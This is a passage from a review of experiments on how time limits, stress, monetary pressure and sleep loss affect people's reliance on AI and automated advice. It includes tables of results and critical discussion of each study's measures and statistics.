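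| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI improved the estimates overall. The time limit caused a statistically significant increase in reliance on the AI, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of estimates with or without the limit. When this happened, the final estimates were further from the truth under the time limit.

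Reliance can increase without more overturned judgements because the two measures count different things. The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. Suppose the true share is 20%, a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI says 50%. If she moves to 30%, the advice has overturned a correct judgement and her error is 10 points. If she is in a hurry and moves to 40%, that still counts as one overturned judgement, but her error is 20 points.

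An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to this explanation. Within the overturned cases, reliance was 0.58 without the time limit and 0.65 with it.

The evidence for larger errors is weak, though. It rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much between cases that the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers did not test it for significance. The equal counts are also inconclusive, because a real rise from 7% to 10% could have gone unnoticed in a sample of this size.

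Even the rise in reliance has another possible explanation. The measure treats any difference between a pathologist's two estimates as a response to the AI. Suppose the AI said 50%, and she ignored it but happened to estimate 30% in the first round and 40% in the second. Her reliance score would be 0.5. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, and the time limit applied in both rounds, so it could have raised the scores without making anyone more deferential. I think some real increase in deference is likely, but 0.06 may overstate it.

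More experienced experts relied on the AI less, with reliance 0.06 lower at each step up across four bands of experience. Experts who had felt more confident about their unaided estimate also relied on the AI slightly less, as Lee and Moray's theory would predict. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Cause and effect may be reversed in that last result, because seeing that a machine agrees with you is reassuring.

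Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can spend two minutes on a difficult slide and make up the time elsewhere, which a countdown would prevent.

### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

In three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants could choose whether to ask for help, whereas the pathologists were always shown the AI's estimate. Participants answered seven problems of a kind that tempts people into a quick, wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

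A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each problem. Hidden instructions told it to give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom worked without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

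People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

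The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people with and without the chatbot.

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every problem except one, and about half had a 30-second limit per problem. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided problem, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on problems where the chatbot was available. It did not make people consult the chatbot more often; they consulted it on 53.9% of problems without the limit and 49.9% with it.

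The time limit did not reliably change how often participants followed wrong answers, which was 74.6% of the time without it and 72.3% with it. They followed correct answers less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%), but the change for correct answers was not statistically significantly different from the change for wrong ones.

According to some accounts of the paper, time pressure made people surrender more. These may be based on a later analysis that pooled the three experiments and included only cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In that analysis, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19, but that ratio compares following the wrong answer with rejecting it and also solving the problem.

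Time pressure cut the share of correct rejections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share of cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. These cases account for most of the change. The ratio is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

The time limit also hurt people who avoided the chatbot. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0% among those who used it once or never. Among more frequent users, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Averaged across both cases, frequent users scored about 50% without the limit and 42% with it. So even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they did about as well as the others without the limit and better with it. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed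 in other ways. Still, reliance under time pressure is not always a failure of judgement.

### Rewards, feedback and individual differences

The third experiment was meant to make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The rest received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

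People given rewards and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of the correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Under signal detection theory, these rates imply that they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a sensitivity of about 1.2, compared with 0.3) and only a little harder to persuade (a criterion of about −0.8, compared with −1.0). A general warning to distrust AI might instead have raised the criterion without improving sensitivity.

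Rewards can put people under pressure to perform, but here the combination of money and feedback helped, even on the problem without the chatbot, where accuracy was 64.2% compared with 42.4%. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two. Either could have made checking seem more worthwhile, since the money made errors more costly and the feedback showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

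Shaw and Nave also measured three traits. In the pooled data from 1,372 people, those who trusted AI more had a larger gap between their accuracy with a correct chatbot and with a faulty one. The gap was smaller for people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*.

Trust was the most consistent of the three traits. In the second experiment, it was the only one that predicted whether people followed the chatbot's answers. Time pressure did not change how any of the traits related to following those answers, so that experiment gives no reason to think that a time limit is especially risky for people who already trust AI.

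### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer rise in over-reliance. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. On-screen rules linked symptoms to medicines, so a participant who took the time could always work out the best treatment. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom to justify its choice.

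Some participants saw the recommendation together with the problem. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each patient. It turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers. They could take longer, but a second clock showed how much of the session was left.

In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the timers. Over-reliance here is the proportion of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants accepted. An acceptable but second-best medicine earned half a mark.

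| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, advice shown first | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Over-reliance, advice shown after own answer | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Seconds per patient, advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per patient, advice shown after own answer | 79 | 55 |
| Accuracy, advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, advice shown after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

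Time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when the advice came first, but only marginally when it came after the participant's own answer. The extra over-reliance did not do much harm. The AI's advice was less than ideal for about 40 in every 100 patients, so a rise in over-reliance from 0.41 to 0.59 means accepting about seven more such recommendations per 100 patients, and roughly half of those were still acceptable medicines. People under time pressure also worked almost twice as fast. Their accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for hurried people without the AI and 0.70 if they had accepted every recommendation.

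In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When advice was shown first, over-reliance was 0.56 with the timers and 0.51 without, which was not a significant difference. But once people had worked against the clock, they kept up the fast pace after the timers disappeared, so the untimed blocks were no longer a fair comparison. This suggests that a rushed hour could affect how people work in the calmer hour after it.

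The result also did not extend to a further group in the larger experiment, who received a random mixture of advice first, advice second and no advice. Time pressure did not increase their over-reliance, which was 0.50 without the timers and 0.44 with them. Without the timers, they accepted more poor advice than people who always saw the advice first, perhaps because they valued advice more when it was scarce.

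Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time people had for each of two stages that most experiments combine. In the first stage, people studied a problem and gave an answer. In the second, they saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. The tasks were solving spatial reasoning problems and estimating how many objects were present.

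More time for the final decision made people more likely to follow the AI. These participants already had an answer, and keeping it was the easiest option. To change it, they had to read the AI's suggestion, compare it with their own answer and decide that the AI was right, all of which take time. The effect of having more time for the first answer depended on the task.

### Why the results conflict

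Researchers who study time pressure often contrast two earlier results. Stephen Rice and colleagues (2008) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when it was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and Rosbach and colleagues cite their work as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance.

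*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites Rieger and Manzey for nearly the opposite finding, that their participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. The two descriptions could both be true if participants followed a lot of bad advice in general but somewhat less of it when rushed.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey concluded that time pressure never improved performance, and that people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid reduced the effect of time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Rieger and Manzey therefore disagree most clearly with Rice and colleagues about whether hurrying people can improve results by making them defer to a good aid.

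Time pressure may push people towards whichever answer is easiest to give, which would explain much of the remaining conflict. The easiest answer is usually the aid's when advice appears with the problem, and people's own when they have already committed to one. This would account for why over-reliance in the alien task rose most when advice came first, and why Cao and colleagues found that people followed advice less when the final decision was rushed. It also fits an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022). According to Swaroop and colleagues, that experiment found that people with more time were better able to move away from an AI's recommendation and use their own knowledge.

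In Shaw and Nave's experiment, it is less clear which way of answering was easiest. The chatbot could save people from thinking, but they had to ask it and read the reply within the 30-second limit. Guessing was probably quicker for some people, which may be why the limit did not increase use of the chatbot.

A time limit can increase over-reliance only by preventing checks that people would otherwise have made. The aliens' treatment rules were on the screen and took more than a minute to work through, so a time limit could prevent a lot of checking. Pathologists would have to count cells to check an estimate properly, which they rarely do even without a time limit. Shaw and Nave's problems were easy to check with a little arithmetic, but people who consulted the chatbot accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers even with unlimited time, so most of them may not have been checking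 anyway.

An experiment by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft (2024), which Salatino and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. People accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They had the information they needed to check the advice, but they detected fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

The results also depend on how unanswered questions are scored. Shaw and Nave counted them as wrong, so someone who read a correct answer from the chatbot but didn't type it in time would have looked like someone who had rejected good advice. Suppose that, in 100 cases where people consulted a faulty chatbot under a time limit, 72 followed it, 18 rejected it and 10 ran out of time. The rate of following is 72% of all cases but 80% of the answered ones. If the rate without the limit were 75%, the limit would appear to reduce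 over-reliance slightly when all cases are counted, but increase it when only answered cases are. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their timer run past zero, but this meant participants could ignore it.

| | Where time was short | At the deadline | Effect on use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Both the unaided and the aided estimate | Countdown expired and restricted further input | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, with no more overturned judgements |
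| Shaw and Nave | The whole problem, including consulting the chatbot | Unanswered problems counted as wrong | No reliable change in following wrong answers |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | The whole problem | Timer ran past zero | Over-reliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | Both the first and the final answer | Timer ran past zero | Over-reliance rose marginally, from 0.36 to 0.44 |
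| Cao and colleagues | First answer and final decision, varied separately | Not compared here | Less following when the final decision was rushed |

Other experiments are hard to place in the table because they measured something else. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions using an automated planner. Under time pressure, people used the automation more often, but their overall strategy did not change significantly. The more frequent use doesn't show that they accepted the planner's output without checking it.

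In the user study for *Offloading Score* (2026), people completed longer pieces of work with AI tools, which is probably closer to how many people now use language models than judging a series of yes-or-no recommendations. Those with less time delegated more of the work and reused more of the output with little editing. But the score measures how much people relied on the tool, and it may be sensible to delegate work that the tool does well.

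Salatino and colleagues tested 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels who played drone operators. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. If they took too long, the program moved on to the next trial. In the hardest scenarios, attacking would kill enemies but might harm civilians, while holding back might endanger allied troops.

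The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but they reported only how often people attacked and how responsible they felt, not how often they followed the AI. Neither time pressure nor the AI had a reported effect on the attack rate. On a scale from −100 to 100, average feelings of responsibility fell from 75 to 69 with the AI and from 73 to 71 under time pressure. People can feel less responsible without having deferred to the AI, so this is at best indirect evidence of over-reliance. The fall under time pressure was also very small, and people may reasonably feel less responsible for a decision when they have only four seconds to make it.

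### When the advice is the load

In all these experiments, the load came from other tasks, difficult cases or time limits. Advice can also add to the load. A person who has already formed a view must read the recommendation, compare it with that view and decide which to trust, perhaps dozens of times a day. This problem is familiar to clinicians who face constant alerts.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice would reduce this burden. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on only some, and the second group knew that it advised selectively.

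The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the selective AI gave no advice and made sure that all the advice was sound, so the selective AI's advice was no better than the other AI's. Participants did not learn whether their decisions or the AI's recommendations had been right.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while others tended to accept less. In the first group, acceptance of the constant AI's advice declined during the experiment, even though the advice never got worse. The decline was smaller with the selective AI. The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the effort of reconciling the advice with one's own judgement. On their account, confident people were spared this effort when the AI gave no advice, whereas less confident people had to decide without help.

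The effect on acceptance comes from a randomised experiment, but the explanation for it is less certain. The researchers measured how burdened people felt but did not control it, so irritation with the AI might have led people both to report a heavier burden and to reject more of its advice. The "experts" were people who thought they knew a lot, and they may have been wrong. The advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. Accepting more advice from an aid that makes mistakes could be harmful.

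Still, the result is evidence against the idea that load makes people defer to machines. People can save effort by accepting advice unchecked when they have no answer of their own, or by ignoring it when they already have one. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments found engaging with AI recommendations so demanding that they left them out of their final judgements.

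The finance experiment suggests that confident reviewers might welcome the kind of aid McLaughlin and Spiess proposed, which returns "don't know" in borderline cases, and might pay more attention to the advice it does give. But novices may want help most in those borderline cases.

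## Experiments on acute stress and performance pressure

Researchers use "stress" to mean at least three things that don't always occur together. One is a bodily response, in which the heart speeds up and the body releases the hormone cortisol. Another is anxiety, the feeling that something bad may be about to happen. The third is *performance pressure*, which people are under when money or reputation depends on how well they do. Someone who puts a hand in ice water has a bodily response but little reason to fear being judged. A worker who loses 80 cents for each mistake is under performance pressure, but her pulse may not change.

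### How researchers induce stress and check for it

The standard laboratory method for inducing acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants prepare for a few minutes, then spend five minutes in a mock job interview and five minutes doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel that evaluates them. PsyPost's *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* describes a group version in which the panel wore white coats and gave no encouragement. The test combines being judged with having no control over what happens. A control group usually does a placebo version with similar steps but no threat of judgement.

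Researchers can also induce stress more quickly. The protocol for *Predicting price intervals under exogenously induced stress* used an ice pack wrapped around each participant's arm. *Reading Between the Heat* (2023) showed people frightening film clips, gave them 30 seconds to prepare a song to sing in front of others, or had them recall a bad memory.

*Acute Psychological Stress Disrupts Attentional Bias to Threat-Related Stimuli* reports that heart rate rises within seconds of a stressor, while cortisol takes several minutes to peak. Researchers therefore measure cortisol in saliva samples taken at several times. Its level is also naturally high around waking, so *How to disentangle psychobiological stress reactivity and recovery* (2017) ran the Trier test between 1 pm and 5 pm, after participants had rested for about an hour.

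People differ widely in how their bodies respond to a stress test. Among the 27 people in *Insights on Modelling Physiological, Appraisal, and Affective Indicators of Stress* (2022), the change in cortisol after the test ranged from a fall of 0.67 nanomoles per litre to a rise of 23.6, with a median rise of 4.25. A "stressed" group can therefore include people whose cortisol barely changed. A rise in cortisol or heart rate shows that the body reacted, but not that the person felt anxious, since a brisk walk also raises the heart rate. To measure anxiety, researchers have to ask people how they feel, often with a questionnaire called the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory.

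### Stress with a good adviser and a poor one

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) gave 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all on active duty, either the Trier test or the placebo version. They expected stress to increase reliance on automation, partly because people who took synthetic cortisol in an earlier experiment did worse on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

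The participants then tried to learn a pattern by predicting whether the next number would be 1, 2 or 3. They answered, saw an AI partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but participants heard at the start that both were right about 90% of the time. Everyone earned $0.40 per correct answer, but only half knew this during the task. The researchers called this half the motivated group.

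The Trier test induced stress. Cortisol was higher in the stressed group afterwards, and anxiety scores rose by almost 10 points on a scale from 20 to 80. People followed the better partner more, but neither stress nor the money had a significant effect on reliance in the full sample.

The abstract nevertheless reports that both stress and motivation affected reliance on the better partner, a result based on the 63 men alone. Among men who did not know about the money, stressed men followed the better partner less than unstressed men did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among men who knew about it, stress made no difference. Stress may have stopped the unmotivated men from noticing how good the partner was. But the groups had only about 15 men each, and the researchers analysed men separately because the men's results differed from the combined ones, so the finding needs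 replication.

McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer. Men followed the AI partner that was right 60% of the time in 51% to 60% of disagreements. The paper treats this as a good sign because it is close to the partner's reliability, but that is a doubtful standard. Suppose a participant's first answers are right half the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When she disagrees with this partner, the partner is right in 50% of cases, she is right in 33%, and both are wrong in the rest. Unless she can tell these cases apart, she should switch every time. The same assumptions imply that people would disagree with their partners on 56% of trials, which matches the observed rate. The paper does not separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones, so it cannot show whether stress made people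 easier to mislead.

A more recent experiment leaves the same question open. In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) asked 36 people to read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. Twelve people read about a mild emergency, 12 about a moderate one and 12 about a severe one. They all then planned a schedule and chose supplies for quarantine, with suggestions from an AI adviser.

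Those who imagined the severe emergency trusted the adviser less than those who imagined the mild one (3.7 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but they did not accept significantly more or less of its advice. When they chose supplies for a group, they accepted 55% of the suggestions that differed from their own choice, compared with 30% in the mild condition. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance, but six of them said in interviews that they relied on the AI for the group's supplies, and one said they felt unsure of the right choice. Lee and Moray's theory predicts such reliance when self-confidence falls further than trust.

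In McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, by contrast, stress increased reported trust in both partners. The two experiments therefore found opposite effects on trust and no overall effect on behaviour. Yang and colleagues' tasks had no correct answers, so nobody could accept a wrong recommendation.

Very few researchers have both induced stress and measured how often people accept wrong recommendations from a machine, and neither of these two experiments did both. A 2019 review, *Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids*, identified critical gaps in what was known about the subject, and this one is still largely open. The evidence doesn't support confident claims that stress makes people defer to AI or distrust it.

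### What a stressed person attends to

When direct evidence is lacking, people often rely on Easterbrook's idea that arousal narrows attention. In his account, people stop using peripheral cues first, which can help because some of those cues are distractions. As arousal increases further, they also lose cues they need. Moderate stress could therefore improve performance on a simple task and harm it on a task that requires information from many sources.

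To apply this to an aid, we have to know which cue is central. The aid's output probably is when it's a red warning in the middle of a cockpit display, but probably isn't when it's a line of advice in the corner of a patient's electronic record. In McGuire and Bernkopf's task, people had already committed to an answer when the advice appeared, so either their answer or the advice could have been central.

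Stress also affects people's attention differently. *Acute Psychological Stress Disrupts Attentional Bias to Threat-Related Stimuli* cites two studies in which people with a large cortisol response became more watchful for angry faces, while those with a small response avoided them. Under stress, some people might likewise focus on an alarm that others try to ignore.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. A researcher can call an aid a central cue if stressed people follow it more, or a peripheral one if they follow it less. In a fair test, researchers would decide which cue is central before the experiment, perhaps by tracking where unstressed people look, and then check whether stress reduces the use of all other cues.

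### Anxiety and human advisers

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) bears more closely on wrong advice, though its advisers were human. Across eight experiments, it reported that anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more than people in a neutral state. Other negative emotions did not have the same effect. Anxiety appeared to make people more receptive to advice by lowering their self-confidence. It also made them worse at processing information, but that did not explain why they took more advice.

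They also reported that anxious people failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. In signal detection terms, anxiety would then both lower the criterion for accepting advice and reduce sensitivity. Together, these changes would make someone reviewing an aid's recommendations more likely to accept its mistakes.

The anxiety paper is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as established evidence, because nobody can check its results from the records of Francesca Gino's two co-authors. After allegations of data fraud in other papers by Gino, which she denies, some of her co-authors set up the Many Co-Authors project to record where the data for each of her papers came from. Both of her co-authors on the anxiety paper said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they did not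 know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. The project did not vet these answers, and missing data do not show that a result is false.

One of the two studies in *Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes* was an experiment with 48 people that used a variation of the Trier test to induce anxiety. Anxiety made people seek more information only after a large change in their surroundings. If this carries over to algorithmic recommendations, an anxious reviewer might start checking after a surprising recommendation but not after a wrong one that looks ordinary.

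### Losing money for mistakes

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, studied performance pressure using a task people had little reason to care about. Online workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. They answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could change their answer. Nobody told them whether they had been right. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's verdict was wrong for half of them.

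Some workers expected fixed pay, while others expected a bonus that would shrink with every wrong answer. In one block of reviews, each mistake would take $0.80 off a $2 bonus, so three mistakes would wipe it out. In the other block, each mistake would take $0.10 off a $1 bonus. The researchers eventually paid everybody the same bonus. In the first version of the paper, 85 workers saw only the AI's verdict, and another 76 also saw an explanation that highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the AI.

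| Compared with fixed pay | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 per mistake, no explanation | More often | No difference |
| $0.10 per mistake, no explanation | No reliable difference | Less often |
| $0.80 per mistake, with explanation | No reliable difference | Less often, but not significantly |
| $0.10 per mistake, with explanation | No reliable difference | Less often |

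Haduong and Smith's results gave little support to their conclusion, repeated in the paper's title, that pressure improved the use of AI advice. The larger penalty helped people resist wrong advice only in comparison with the smaller penalty, which had made them worse at it. Haduong and Smith wrote that pressure reduced over-reliance, but people had improved at switching to right advice, which means pressure reduced under-reliance. With explanations, that improvement was no longer significant, and the researchers suspected that the highlighting was too persuasive.

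The effects were also tiny. Among 85 people, an effect as small as the one for right advice could be statistically significant only if the analysis counted each decision separately, even though decisions by the same person are not independent. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, about the same as chance. Because the AI was right only about half the time, following it more could not have helped much. Workers needed to get better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice, and the accuracy figures don't show that they did.

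In the second version of the paper, from 2025, Haduong and Smith instead reported mixed to negative effects. The study had 302 workers and two forms of pressure, a loss of $0.80 per mistake or a 30-second limit. Some workers saw the highlighted words, and others saw a short argument, written by ChatGPT, for the AI's verdict. In the appendix's statistical model, pressure was associated with a fall of 0.043 in the rate of resisting wrong advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, and explanations with a fall of 0.069. Both falls were statistically significant, as were smaller falls in overall accuracy. Pressure had no significant effect on switching to right advice.

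The later version deserves more weight because it is larger, but it isn't decisive either. Its model has a single figure for pressure, so one cannot tell from it whether the money or the time limit did the harm. The model also associates greater trust in the adviser with more resistance to wrong advice, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers may have scored the trust questions backwards, but the result is still a reason for caution about the whole table.

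Money did help in a different task. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and were reminded of this at every question.

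| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.3 | 4.5 |

When the AI was available, having money at stake made people consult it less and answer more accurately. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and having money at stake still raised accuracy, from 7% to 14%, so it must also have made people reject more of the advice they saw. Even so, they were far worse off than people without the AI. Based on the averages in the table, someone with money at stake would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

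The two tasks differ in how much extra care could help. A worker who spends longer on a hotel review still has no good way to tell whether it is fake, while someone who doubts the AI about a film can search her memory, look the answer up or admit that she doesn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked answers up. Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems were also easy to check, and bonuses combined with feedback helped people reject wrong answers to them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which higher stakes justify a check only if it can catch errors.

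Neither team measured anxiety or any bodily response, so the incentive of a few cents may have affected their results by making people try harder rather than by causing stress.

### Being seen to use the advice

Concern about their reputation can make people less willing to follow good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people sort blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" and "oven". They gave an answer, then saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. Afterwards, everyone had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

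Those who expected the review switched to the AI's answer in 72% of disagreements, compared with 79% in the other group. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. For every hundred pictures, they accepted 4.5 fewer recommendations and got 2.7 fewer answers right, which is about six fewer correct answers for every ten extra rejections. They were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people compared with 27).

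The uneasy participants took less advice, whereas Gino and colleagues would have predicted that they would take more. Here the unease came from the advice itself, because the caller would see them take it. These participants worried about how following a recommendation would look, while McLaughlin and Spiess describe a fear of being blamed for departing from one.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found the same effect when more was at stake. Almog hired 450 remote workers for a similar job, and good feedback from an evaluator could earn them a longer contract. Workers followed the AI less, and did worse, when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Telling the evaluator that the workers had a strong record did not remove the effect. The workers feared that relying heavily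 on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

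## Experiments on sleep loss and long periods of work

Sleep loss is easier to verify than stress because researchers can keep people in a laboratory overnight, watch them, and have them wear a wrist device that records movement. Even so, two experiments on sleep loss and advice had conflicting results. In one, tired people checked an aid more carefully than rested people did, while in the other they gave more weight to somebody else's guess.

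### Checking an aid after a night awake

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) asked 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system. When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. For most of each session, an aid named the cause, and for half the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They had practised for four hours and passed a 45-minute test on another day. The researchers had warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

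Every student did one session from 10 am to 2 pm and another from 4 am to 8 am after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses across the two sessions and then a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

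The students' clicks help to explain the difference. The seven who followed the aid's error during the day had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed to check it, while the other nine had opened all of them. This looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, because the seven had not seen all the contrary evidence. They had also checked less and less as the aid kept being right, as the attentional account predicts.

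The 32 students still checked thoroughly at night, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% by day. They also took longer to order a repair at night, 22.7 seconds compared with 19.6. Some of that difference may reflect slowness rather than care, because the time was measured from the alarm to the first repair order. The share of readings opened is better evidence of care, since being slow does not lead people to open more readings.

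The extra care had drawbacks, much as the theory of compensatory control predicts. The students also had to click on a communication icon whenever it appeared, and at night their responses slowed as the session went on. They also reported more effort. In the last 40 minutes of each session they worked without the aid, and those who had used the more automated version took longer to fix faults at night than by day, while those who had used the diagnosis-only version did not.

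Reichenbach and her colleagues had reason to expect less checking at night, because sleep-deprived operators in an earlier experiment by Hockey and others had looked at less information while monitoring a similar system. They found the opposite and suggested that tired people become more cautious because they know they are prone to mistakes. They cited two studies in which sleep loss made people take fewer risks. However, *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, reports that fatigued people tend to value short-term rewards over long-term ones, which would favour skipping the check.

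They also suggested that checking gave the students something to do. The workload was fairly light, and clicking through graphs at 5 am may have helped them stay awake. If so, the result may not carry over to a busy night shift, where staying awake is easier and there is less time.

### Taking advice after a night awake

In the experiment by Häusser and colleagues, 46 students stayed up all night in the laboratory and 50 slept normally. The next morning they estimated 30 flight distances, saw an adviser's estimate of each, and answered again. They believed the advice came from two people who had ranked 7th and 52nd for accuracy among 100 who had done the task before. The higher-ranked adviser's estimates were wrong by 16% on average, and the lower-ranked adviser's by 55%.

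| | Slept | Awake all night |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, both advisers | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Weight of advice, mediocre adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Weight of advice, good adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Average error of first estimates | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| Fall in error after mediocre advice (percentage points) | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Fall in error after good advice (percentage points) | 19.9 | 26.9 |

The sleep-deprived students gave more weight to advice overall. With the good adviser, the difference in weight was not statistically significant.

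Both groups took too little good advice. After receiving it, each group had an average error of about 23%, when copying the adviser would have brought it down to 16%. The tired students took slightly more of the good advice than the rested ones, which was enough for them to catch up, so the results don't really support calling this over-reliance.

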